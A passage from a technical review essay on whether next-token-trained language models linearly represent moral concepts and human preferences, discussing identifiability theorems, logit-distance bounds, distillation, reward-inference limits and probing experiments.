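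The experiment on real images is weaker evidence than the theorem. It used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with only two dimensions in the last layer. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so the predictions weren't close. The result shows that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions do so in practice. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into something like a ring, where each has only two neighbours, while a language model has far more dimensions.

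In another experiment, on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues varied network width from 16 to 256 units per layer. Wider networks ended up with more similar predictions and representations. Large language models may therefore behave better than the worst case allows, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### How close is close enough?

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the 2026 sequel, Nielsen and colleagues compare the models' scores, called logits. They first subtract the average unembedding from each model's unembeddings, which doesn't affect its predictions. The squared logit distance is the sum of squared score differences over all tokens, averaged over texts. In the four-word example, it is 2ρ², shown in the last column of the table.

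If the squared logit distance is d², the mean canonical correlation between the two models' representations is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions that they span. For the four words, μ is ρ², so the bound is 1 − 2ρ²/(2ρ²) = 0. It promises nothing at any value of ρ, as it should. For two models with identical scores, the bound is 1, which recovers the exact linear relation.

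A related bound covers individual concepts, and its proof is short. Suppose a probe on the first model gives the probability of each value of a concept, such as "condemned" and "not condemned", through a softmax of linear scores. Stack the unembeddings of all tokens as the columns of a matrix G. If the unembeddings span the space, we can write the probe's weights as GB for some matrix B. The probe's scores are then Bᵀ times the model's logits, plus constants. Now build a probe for the second model with the same B and the second model's unembeddings. Its scores differ from the first probe's by at most ‖B‖ times the difference between the logits, where ‖B‖ is the most that B can stretch a vector. Since the KL divergence between two softmax distributions is at most half the squared difference in their scores, the new probe's average divergence from the old one is at most

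½‖B‖²d².

A probe for a value needs only a small B if it compares the scores of "wrong" and "fine". But if a concept has little influence on any next word, the unembeddings hardly vary along its direction, so reproducing its probe takes large weights and therefore a large B. The guarantee is then weak for that concept, even when the models agree closely on everything else.

Language models train on cross-entropy, not on logit distance, so the remaining question is whether a small KL divergence ensures a small logit distance. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it does if both models give every token a probability of at least τ after every text, with τ below 1/3:

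d² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × KL divergence.

The factor 1/τ appears because a small error δ in the score of a token with probability τ adds only about τδ²/2 to the divergence, so the scores of rare tokens can have large errors even when the divergence is small.

For τ = 0.00001, log τ is about −11.5, so 4(log τ)² is about 530 and the whole factor is about 53 million. This guarantees that d² is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00000002. The sentence-completion guarantee required an excess loss of about 0.00045 in its most favourable case, which is more than 20,000 times larger.

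Even this choice of τ is optimistic. The probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens τ can't exceed 0.00002, and a model that is confident in a prediction will give many tokens far lower probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues also show that no proof can improve the dependence on 1/τ by more than logarithmic factors.

The earlier paper proposed another distance, based on how the log-probabilities of each token vary from text to text. If two models are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the dimension of the representations. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so ε must be less than 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2 model. The distance between the CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 1.55.

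### Students that lose a concept

Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether the choice of distance matters in training. They used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of a trained "teacher". They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimise the squared or absolute differences in logits.

The most relevant experiment used synthetic pictures of birds. Each picture had one of 33 class labels and one of 33 attribute values, such as a crest colour. The teachers learned both, so a linear classifier could predict the attribute from a teacher's ten-dimensional representation. The students then learned only to match the teachers' class predictions.

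| Model | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of linear attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing would get the attribute right about 3% of the time, so the students trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all linear access to it. They still classified the birds slightly better than their teachers did, so their predictions alone would not have shown the loss.

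This striking result isn't a clean demonstration of the theorem. On the bird pictures, the students trained on logits also finished with a smaller KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the damage to the KL students may come from poor optimisation. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Nielsen and colleagues report no such advantage for the logit students. The gap in mean canonical correlation was also smaller there, with about 0.77 for the logit students and 0.52 for the KL students.

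A drawback of matching the logits is that the student also copies the teacher's scores for very unlikely answers, which may be noise. Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work, so we can't assume that distilling a language model destroys its moral concepts to the same degree. The teachers in this experiment had also learned the attributes from labels, whereas a base model would have to learn moral concepts from text.

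### Limited data and rare texts

The exact theorem compares two models on every possible text. A training corpus contains only some of these texts, and almost every long passage in it occurs once, so the corpus records only one next token for that passage. For data in which each input has a single label, Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can both bring the loss as close to zero as we like and still have representations that are far from linearly related. When the loss is that low, a model gives the recorded token a probability of nearly 1 and every other token almost nothing, as in the bottom row of the four-word example. A language model that doesn't memorise its corpus avoids this extreme, but the training loss alone doesn't ensure that.

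Averaging over texts also hides errors on rare subjects, which is why the sentence-completion guarantee contains the factor 1/γ. If one text in a million is about mistreating a neighbour's pet, a KL divergence of 1 on these texts adds only 0.000001 to the average. That is too small to detect in any realistic comparison of total losses, but the model might not represent what distinguishes cruelty from carelessness in these stories.

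Frequency could also affect whether a linear representation forms at all, which *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies. For a fact such as Vienna being the capital of Austria, a researcher can count how often "Vienna" and "Austria" occur together in the training text. It is harder to know what to count for a moral judgment. People can condemn the narrator who fed the dog without using the words "wrong" or "dog", and many texts contain both words but no condemnation.

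### Representations in the inner layers

Most probing experiments use activations from the middle of a network, where the theorems about f(x) don't apply. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these layers. It distinguishes two properties that other work often treats as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy of the model has the same one, up to simple changes. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables that produced the data. The paper's result for inner layers covers only statistical identifiability, so, like the exact theorem, it compares models only with each other.

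Let h(x) be the representation at an inner layer, and let r be the rest of the network, which turns h(x) into the output. The main condition is that r must not distort distances much. For any two nearby points, the distance between their outputs must be between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L times the original distance. The function r must also be smooth and never send two different points to the same output, and the set of possible representations must be convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

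Suppose two perfectly trained models have the same outputs, so that r(h(x)) = r′(h′(x)). Running the second model's r′ backwards gives

h′(x) = T(h(x)), where T applies r and then the inverse of r′.

Each of the two steps changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)². Convexity extends this from nearby points to all points. An earlier theorem in geometry then implies that T is close to a rigid motion, meaning a combination of rotation, reflection and translation. The remaining error is at most

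c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any two representations and c depends on the number of dimensions.

If L = 0, this guarantee would be stronger than the one for the last layer. A rigid motion preserves angles and distances, so it would make sense to ask whether "cruelty" and "dishonesty" point in similar directions. If the error were at most ε, a linear probe with weights w would still transfer to the other model, and its output would change by at most ‖w‖ε.

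But the constant c is about 2.5 in one dimension and about 18.8 in three. For the error bound to be smaller than Δ in three dimensions, L has to be below about 0.0014, so the rest of the network can stretch or shrink distances by no more than 0.14%. At larger values of L, the bound permits an error as large as the whole set of representations. Nelson and colleagues accept that the condition on distances is difficult to test, but argue that common ways of stabilising training push networks towards it. These methods plausibly have that effect, but they don't bring the distortion anywhere near 0.14%.

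The other conditions also fit language models poorly. One reason to study inner layers is that they can hold information that the last layer drops, such as the narrator's remorse when it has no bearing on the next word. In that case r sends different inner representations to the same output, which violates a condition of the theorem. A model with a maximum text length has only finitely many representations, so they don't form the convex set that the theorem requires. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later layers also use the activations at earlier words, so the output isn't a function of one word's activation vector alone.

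Nelson and colleagues' application of the theorem to next-token predictors has a further gap. They take the last layer as the output, and the proof requires two models with equal predictions to have equal outputs. But the last layers of such models match only up to a linear map, which could stretch distances by any amount. Using the centred logits as the output would repair the argument, since these are equal when the predictions are, but the limit on distortion would then have to cover the unembeddings as well.

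The experiments suggest that the general idea is sound even where the bound is useless. In one, pairs of small networks learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, and the two networks in a pair agreed more closely when their decoding halves distorted distances less. Another compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch between the runs was 13% of the largest distance between representations after the best linear map, and 15% after the best rigid motion.

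Nelson and colleagues call the linear match excellent, which seems generous. The largest distance is an easy standard to measure a mismatch against, and two pairs of masked autoencoders, image models that fill in hidden parts of a picture, had mismatches of only 4% and 5%. Still, the two Pythia runs are far more alike than KL divergence guarantees in the worst case. Something besides the loss probably makes them so similar, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest the early phase of training as one possible cause.

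### How training aligns a concept across contexts

Theorems about finished models provide little information about which concepts become linear during training, or how consistently. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) follows a concept through training in a network simple enough to solve exactly. It uses the abstraction score α to compare the concept's direction in two contexts.

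Take the concept "wrong" in stories about animals and in stories about money. In the first context, the wrong acts are cruel, like feeding the neighbor's dog expired meat, and the acceptable ones are like feeding it fresh meat. In the second, the wrong acts are dishonest, like adding two hours to a timesheet, and the acceptable ones are like recording the true hours. Let u₁ be the average representation of the wrong acts minus that of the acceptable acts in the first context, and u₂ the same difference in the second. Then

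α = u₁·u₂/(‖u₁‖‖u₂‖),

the cosine of the angle between them. If α is 1, wrongness has the same direction in both contexts. If it is 0, the directions are perpendicular.

This matters because researchers often train a probe on one kind of case and hope that it works on others. Suppose a probe uses u₁ as its direction, and its scores on stories about money are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Yang and colleagues show that its error rate there is about

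Φ(−α‖u₂‖/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that someone has already moved the probe's threshold to the right place for the new context. With ‖u₂‖ = 4σ, a probe trained on stories about money would make errors on only 2% of them. A probe trained on stories about animals would do as follows.

| Abstraction score | Error rate on stories about money |
|---|---|
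| 1 | 2% |
| 0.82 | 5% |
| 0.33 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

A probe trained on "wrong because cruel" may therefore fail on "wrong because dishonest" even if the model represents both well. A low score also doesn't rule out a linear probe that works well in both contexts. If u₁ and u₂ are equally long and α is 0.33, a probe that uses their sum as its direction has an error rate of about 5% in each context. But the training data has to include both kinds of wrong, and the probe could still fail on a third kind.

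To predict the score, Yang and colleagues split the average data vector for each type of story into parts. Let s be 1 for wrong acts and −1 for acceptable ones, and let c be 1 for stories about animals and −1 for stories about money. The average is then

a₀ + s·a₁ + c·a₂ + sc·a₃.

Wrongness contributes the vector a₁ in both contexts, plus a vector a₃ whose sign changes between them. The difference between wrong and acceptable acts is therefore 2(a₁ + a₃) for animals and 2(a₁ − a₃) for money. If a₁ and a₃ are perpendicular, the cosine between these differences is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖a₃‖²/‖a₁‖² measures how much of the concept depends on context. This ratio is νx for the inputs and νy for the targets that the network learns to predict.

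Yang and colleagues prove that, at the end of training, the hidden layer of their network has the score

α = (1 − √(νx νy))/(1 + √(νx νy)).

The square root comes from the speed of learning. Late in training, the strength of each part in the hidden layer grows in proportion to the square root of its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets times the elapsed time. Dividing the strength of the reversing part by that of the shared part cancels the time and leaves √(νx νy).

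Suppose νx and νy are both 0.5. The square root of their product is 0.5, and α = 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. This could describe text in which people call the first kind of act "cruel" and the second "dishonest", and use few of the same words for both. Now suppose νx is still 0.5 but νy is only 0.02, because people mostly write "wrong" for both kinds. The square root falls to 0.1, and α = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If either ratio is zero, α is 1.

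A classifier trained on human labels such as "wrong" and "not wrong" has νy = 0, because the label is the same whatever the reason for it. Yang and colleagues note that νy can be substantial in next-token prediction, because each target is sampled from the many words that could follow. A base model may therefore have a less unified direction for wrongness than a network trained on moral labels, even if its training data included much more about morality.

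A trained model's score may also differ from the final score. If νx νy is below 1 and the score starts below its final value, it rises above that value during training and then falls back. The smaller the initial weights, the closer the score gets to 1 and the longer it stays there. Two models trained on the same text could therefore differ in how well a moral probe generalises because of their initial weights or when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues found that gradient descent makes a concept's directions exactly parallel in their simplified problem. The newer result shows that this can be temporary when the data contain a part that reverses.

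The score also depends on depth, because the targets count for more as a deep linear network gains layers. With νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.02, nine hidden layers would raise the last layer's final score from 0.82 to about 0.95. The score would also improve steadily from the first layer to the last, which fits poorly with the language model experiments in which the middle layers have the clearest linear structure.

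These formulas are exact only under strong assumptions. The basic network has two layers, no nonlinear steps and a squared-error loss, and its output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. There are two concepts, all four combinations are equally common, and the parts of the data satisfy a symmetry condition that makes them perpendicular. Adding a nonlinear step can change the results considerably. With ReLU, a common step that replaces negative values with zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Under some further balance conditions, even νy = 0 guarantees a perfect score only if νx is at most 1.

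Yang and colleagues checked the main trends with convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes. As predicted, smaller initial weights gave a higher maximum score, and deeper networks ended with higher scores. They also proved that, in very wide two-layer networks, ReLU and some similar nonlinear steps can't increase the size of the score and generally reduce it. This suggests that removing such a step could improve probes. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing the nonlinear step from the block just before the final activations and measuring 18 bilingual concepts, such as the direction from English words to their Spanish translations. The score rose for all 18, and probe accuracy in new contexts improved or held steady for 17. The average gain was only about one percentage point, and none of the concepts was moral.

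## Whether text determines preferences and intentions

The theorems about hidden causes assume that a perfect reader could infer a narrator's preferences from the text, at least as a probability. This assumes a rule connecting what people want to what they write. If two narrators with opposite preferences would write exactly the same things, no amount of training on their text will let a model tell them apart.

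### Cruelty or incompetence

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone never determines what a person wants. The paper models a person as two functions. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p, which contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes, turns R into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

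The observer in the proof already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. A perfect base model contains roughly the same information about writing, because it gives the probability that people would write each word in any context. The limits on what the observer can infer from behaviour therefore also apply to what the model can infer from text without further assumptions.

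Suppose the narrator who fed the dog makes three choices.

| Situation | Narrator's choice | Dog's welfare | Other option | Dog's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired meat in the fridge | Feeds it to the dog | −1 | Throws it away | 0 |
| Fresh meat left over | Throws it away | 0 | Feeds it to the dog | 1 |
| Hot afternoon | Leaves the water bowl empty | −1 | Fills it | 0 |

A cruel and competent narrator, whose reward is the dog's welfare with the sign reversed, would maximize that reward by always picking the option that is worse for the dog. A kind narrator, whose reward is the dog's welfare, would make the same choices if it always erred and picked the option with the lower reward. A fourth situation wouldn't distinguish them, because they would make the same choice there too.

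Every explanation has a mirror image of this kind. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Any reward function is also compatible with any policy π, because a planner can ignore its input and output π. In the formula that Liu and colleagues derive from log posteriors, each text is equally probable under the cruel narrator and the bungling narrator. The ratio of their posteriors therefore always equals the ratio of their priors, so a probe has no information from the text to distinguish them.

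### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Nobody takes the bungling narrator seriously, and an obvious reason is that the explanation seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, a short extra instruction that applies the planner to the reward function is enough to produce the policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.

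Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One has no preferences and a planner that outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the narrator does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Both consist of the policy and a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so the bungling narrator is about as simple to describe as the cruel one.

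The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the right pair the shortest description. It also requires the right pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture because human errors are so irregular. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's preferences and mistakes would have to include the sizes of many such effects.

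This result doesn't settle what a network represents. The shortest program for the narrator's behaviour might still compute the narrator's fondness for the dog as an intermediate step, because one number would then explain many choices. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent helps. Alice, playing poker against Bob, bets that her hand is the better one. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand and lead to the same bet, but the calculations differ. Examining her calculation tells us which reward function she has, provided that the quantity we take for "chance of winning" really is that. Probing a language model relies on the same kind of assumption.

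### What rational choice leaves open

If we assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's long-run value, we rule out a narrator who systematically chooses badly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same under this assumption.

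One of them, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s of the world and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′, where γ is the person's discount factor for each step into the future. For example, γ could be 0.9, and Φ could be 10 when the dog is ill and 0 when it is well.

| Step | Amount added to the reward |
|---|---|
| The dog falls ill | 9 |
| The dog stays ill | −1 |
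| The dog recovers | −10 |
| The dog stays well | 0 |

If the original reward for making the dog ill was −5, the new one is 4, but the narrator acts no differently because later penalties cancel this increase of 9. If the dog recovers the next day, the penalty is 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If the dog never recovers, a penalty of 1 every day also adds up to 9 after discounting. So even a noisily rational person's behaviour doesn't determine whether the reward for a single act is positive or negative, though it does determine how whole courses of action from the same starting point compare, averaged over chance.

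The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an act. Suppose doubtful meat makes the dog ill half the time. A reward of −4 if it falls ill and 0 if it doesn't has the same average as a reward of −2 either way, so both lead to the same choices. But if the meat becomes certain to cause illness, the first reward function gives −4 and the second gives −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds in a new environment differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give any average reward. This matters for inferring preferences from existing text and applying them to situations nobody has written about.

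A perfectly rational person's choices leave even more undetermined, because they reveal which option is best but not by how much. Noise in the choices helps, because under this model someone who picks A over B 95% of the time prefers it about three times as strongly as someone who picks it 73% of the time. Enough noisy comparisons between parts of different courses of action determine the reward function almost completely. But this requires exact choice frequencies, and a web corpus hardly ever shows one person facing the same choice enough times to estimate them. It also requires noise of exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely fit such models.

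### What people write about each other's motives

People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes cognitive science models of how people make such judgments. In these models, an observer assumes that goals and beliefs guide a person's actions, then works out the goals and beliefs from the actions by Bayesian inference.

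Text is full of sentences that, by ordinary standards, distinguish a mistake from malice. For example, a narrator writes "I never checked the date," and a commenter replies "Read the label next time" or "You did that on purpose." These sentences don't refute the theorem, because writing an apology is also an action. The same apology could come from a narrator who is sorry or from one who wants to seem callous and fails.

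But a model that predicts the comments has to predict which motive readers will attribute to the narrator. The text can determine the attributed motive because readers state it. Treating the attribution as correct requires assuming that readers usually judge motives correctly. That assumption seems reasonable in the expired meat case, and in daily life we have no better way to judge motives. A probe for the narrator's remorse, if it works, is therefore best understood as detecting what a competent reader would conclude.

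The assumption is weaker where readers disagree or nobody notices the error. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a corpus with text from both groups contains more than one set of conventions for explaining behaviour. They also point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently. The buyer who overpaid for chocolate because of a social security number won't write that down, and neither will the commenters. Text is most informative about mistakes people already recognise, but a system meant to act on people's real preferences would also need to account for unrecognised ones.

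### Many writers, one at a time

A training corpus has millions of narrators who want different things, whereas the text discussed so far has had only one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations influence the continuation.

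The argument rests on a simple picture of writing. A writer with beliefs B and desires D is drawn at random from a population, forms an intention I that suits them, and produces an utterance U that carries it out:

p(B, D) → p(I | B, D) → p(U | I).

The model has access only to the utterances. In this picture, beliefs and desires affect the words only through the intention, which makes intentions easier to recover than the desires behind them. A narrator who intends to apologise usually does so within the next few sentences, which makes the intention clear. But one narrator may apologise out of remorse and another to avoid a quarrel with the neighbour. If both form the same intention, the apology doesn't show which desire produced it, though other passages might if the text is long enough.

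Andreas illustrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its articles come from authors who believe one set of propositions, a third from authors who believe another, and a third from authors who believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's representation halfway through an article. Starting the network from the average representation for one type made it write in that type's manner 89% of the time.

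The network has no beliefs about the encyclopedia's subject, since the articles contradict each other. Andreas makes the same point about language models trained on writers who disagree, where beliefs exist only for the individual agents the model represents in context. In a similar case with real text, a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews had a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. The neuron tracked the individual reviewer's opinion of the product. Andreas warns that such findings cover only a small part of a writer's state, and that learning hidden variables without labels often finds the wrong ones.

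To predict the rest of a post, a model needs to estimate the preferences of that post's writer, not only how common those preferences are among all writers. Suppose 30% of the people who write about a barking dog hate it and 70% are fond of it. Those who hate it write "Maybe now it will shut up" in 9% of their posts, and those who are fond of it write this as a joke in 1% of theirs. After that sentence, the probability that the writer hates the dog is 0.027/(0.027 + 0.007), or about 79%. The model needs the 79% to predict what comes next. It also needs the 30% as a starting point, but that figure is the same for every post, so the network can store it in its weights, and the representation of a particular post need not include it.

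Public opinion varies from act to act, and people write about it, so a model that continues "Most people would say that was" has to estimate how many would condemn the act. That estimate is a belief about a population. Getting from there to "what humanity wants" would also take a rule for combining people's preferences, and different rules can give different answers. If six writers slightly prefer one policy and four strongly prefer another, a vote favors the first, but adding up the strength of their preferences could favor the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbot training, where the score produced by pooling many people's comparisons is not a neutral "human preference" but depends on the sampling, the assumed model of how people choose, and the loss function. No writer in the corpus writes on behalf of everyone's combined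 preferences, so predicting the text doesn't require choosing a rule for combining them.

### A natural concept or a close proxy

A predictor might still form a general concept of human values if the concept saved enough computation. Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* argues for this, but first grants that accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee such a concept. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do. The simulation would contain their values, but they would be as hard to identify there as in the people themselves.

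A molecular simulation of a forest needs no separate variable for trees. Yet many networks trained only for prediction have a neuron or a direction in their activations that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about an object still matters far away from it. The positions of the cells in a trunk make no predictable difference to someone across the field, because noise swamps their influence. A network with limited capacity can't track every cell, so it keeps the summary. Wentworth expects values to be part of the natural summary of a person, as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in some simple way. He has since narrowed the claim to the things people care about, and is less sure that the values themselves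 are a natural concept.

In a story, "far away" can mean many sentences later. Whether the narrator likes the dog affects the call to the vet, the note to the neighbor and the tone of the comments, while the brand of the meat soon stops mattering. A rough idea of what people generally want helps predict novels, complaint letters and advice columns. This is a good reason to expect a compact concept of some kind, but it doesn't prove that there is one or that it would be linearly accessible.

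The rival view is that prediction favours a close proxy for people's values, such as what they say they value. The strongest argument for this view assumes that people's values influence their writing only through what they are willing to say. If so, once a model represents what a writer is willing to say, also representing the writer's real values doesn't improve its predictions of the text. For example, if most people publicly condemn padding a timesheet but privately see nothing wrong with it, a model that used the private view to predict public statements would do worse than one that used the public view.

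But people's private views also leave traces in text. People confess anonymously, describe what their colleagues do, and write one thing to a manager and another to a friend. A model that predicts all of this text needs to represent both what people say and some of what they privately think. I see no reason to expect a model to represent only one of these, so a researcher has to consider which one a probe picks out.

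Which concept the probe finds depends on the labels, and these come from raters. Suppose the raters' approval and people's real values disagree about 5% of acts, and a tenth of the labels are random errors about what raters approve. Among 40 labelled acts, about two would distinguish the two concepts, too few to matter much. Among 2,000, about a hundred would, and about 90 of those would be labelled according to approval. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore pushes the probe towards approval. Wentworth describes this problem for systems trained on human feedback, and hopes for labels good enough to point to values but too noisy to reveal the process that produced them. He concedes that such labels may not be possible, and gives the whole approach about a 10% chance of producing a system with the right values.

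### A reward function in the scores?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Generalist Reward Models*. They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, which anyone can compute from the model's next-token scores. If so, nobody would need to search the activations for a direction.

The argument treats writing as a series of choices. Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and sa the text with that token added. A noisily rational writer with reward r(s, a) chooses tokens in proportion to exp Q(s, a), where

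Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa) and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

Q is the reward for the token plus the value V of the text it leads to. (A temperature, set to 1 here, controls how noisy the choices are.) Inverse reinforcement learning runs this backwards and looks for the Q that makes the observed choices most likely. Next-token training does the same with the model's scores, so the scores are a valid Q. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected the two methods, recasting one form of inverse reinforcement learning as an extension of ordinary likelihood training. The reward for a token is then Q(s, a) − V(sa). Since log p(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

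r(s, a) = log p(a | s) + V(s) − V(sa).

When we add up the rewards for a whole reply, the intermediate values cancel. With the value of the finished text set to zero, what remains is

total reward = log p(reply | prompt) + V(prompt).

The algebra is correct, and it implies that when two replies answer the same prompt, the one to which the model assigns the higher probability gets the higher reward. Li and colleagues also note that responses which occur often in the training data get a higher reward. If the joke "Maybe now it will shut up" has a probability of 0.02 and "I paid the vet's bill" has a probability of 0.0001, the joke's reward is higher by log 200, or about 5.3.

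The same derivation works for any sequence. A model trained on weather records from Seville has a reward function that favours sunshine, even though the weather doesn't result from anyone's choices. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that the reward captures the logical consistency of the data, but a network trained on Andreas's self-contradictory encyclopedia would also have a reward function.

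The model's predictions don't even determine the rewards for single tokens. The terms V(s) − V(sa) are a case of potential shaping without discounting. Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes V but not the probabilities, so two models with identical predictions can assign different rewards to the same token. Li and colleagues accept that the true reward can't be recovered even from perfect knowledge of the writer's behaviour. They prove that the model's reward ranks pairs of replies almost as the true reward does, if the writer is noisily rational and the model predicts the writer well. For replies of H tokens, the error in the probability of preferring one reply to another is at most Hε/2, where ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For 500 tokens, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.004. Training on average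 loss doesn't guarantee errors that small for rare tokens.

The link from text to preferences depends on assuming that the writer is noisily rational, and behaviour can't confirm that assumption. Having many writers causes a further problem. Suppose 70% of writers are kind and would end the dog story with "sorry" nine times out of ten and with "good riddance" otherwise, while the other 30% are hostile and do the reverse. The reward for "sorry" minus the reward for "good riddance" is log 9, or about 2.2, for the kind writers and −2.2 for the hostile ones. A model of the mixture gives "sorry" a probability of 0.66, which implies a reward difference of log(0.66/0.34), also about 0.66. This matches neither group's reward difference nor the average across writers, which is 0.88.

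The experiments don't test whether base models contain human values. On RM-Bench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses, the method averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preference data. But the scores came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model whose probabilities already reflect its developers' choices about how it should answer. The calculation also departed from the theory by giving later tokens less weight. In some tests, the weight fell by 5% with each token, so the fifty-first token counted for about 8% as much as the first.

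In a more revealing test, Li and colleagues told the model to judge as an academic, a business person, a writer or an entertainer would, and compared its rankings with preferences from each field. On the academic preferences, the model was 77% accurate with the academic instructions and 30% accurate, well below chance, with the entertainment instructions. Li and colleagues rightly present this as flexibility, but it also means that the reward depends on which speaker the prompt describes.

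One can also prompt the model for a judgment. Li and colleagues show that their formula includes an existing method in which the model reads an answer, then the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". If the question were instead "Would most people call this wrong?", the reward would track a prediction about public opinion rather than the frequency of the story. This is much closer to a representation of values, but it depends on the question, as the guarantees about sentence completion do.

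A linear readout of the representation also seems to work better as a reward model than the log-probabilities. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same preferred and rejected responses, starting from the same six post-trained models. The version based on log-probabilities, measured relative to the original model, relied more on the particular words in a response. It usually did worse on paraphrases and translations, though it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their analysis of training explains the weakness by showing that raising this version's reward for "I took the dog to the vet" can leave its reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

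## Probing pretrained models for moral judgments and wellbeing

No theorem about prediction establishes which moral concepts a particular network encodes, so researchers have to test for them. An early test for wellbeing, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan et al., 2024), used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, which has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Crowdworkers had ranked the scenarios in each pair by how pleasant a typical person in the United States would find them. For example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a sour laundry detergent pod.

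### One direction for pleasantness

Freire and colleagues recorded a last-layer vector for each scenario and applied principal component analysis (PCA). Without using labels, PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The researchers kept the first few components, subtracted one scenario's values from the other's in each pair, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which scenario was more pleasant. With a single component, the regression uses the labels to determine little more than which end of the direction is pleasant.

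The leading component of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. This is a strong form of linear access because the component reached its accuracy with only one number per scenario.

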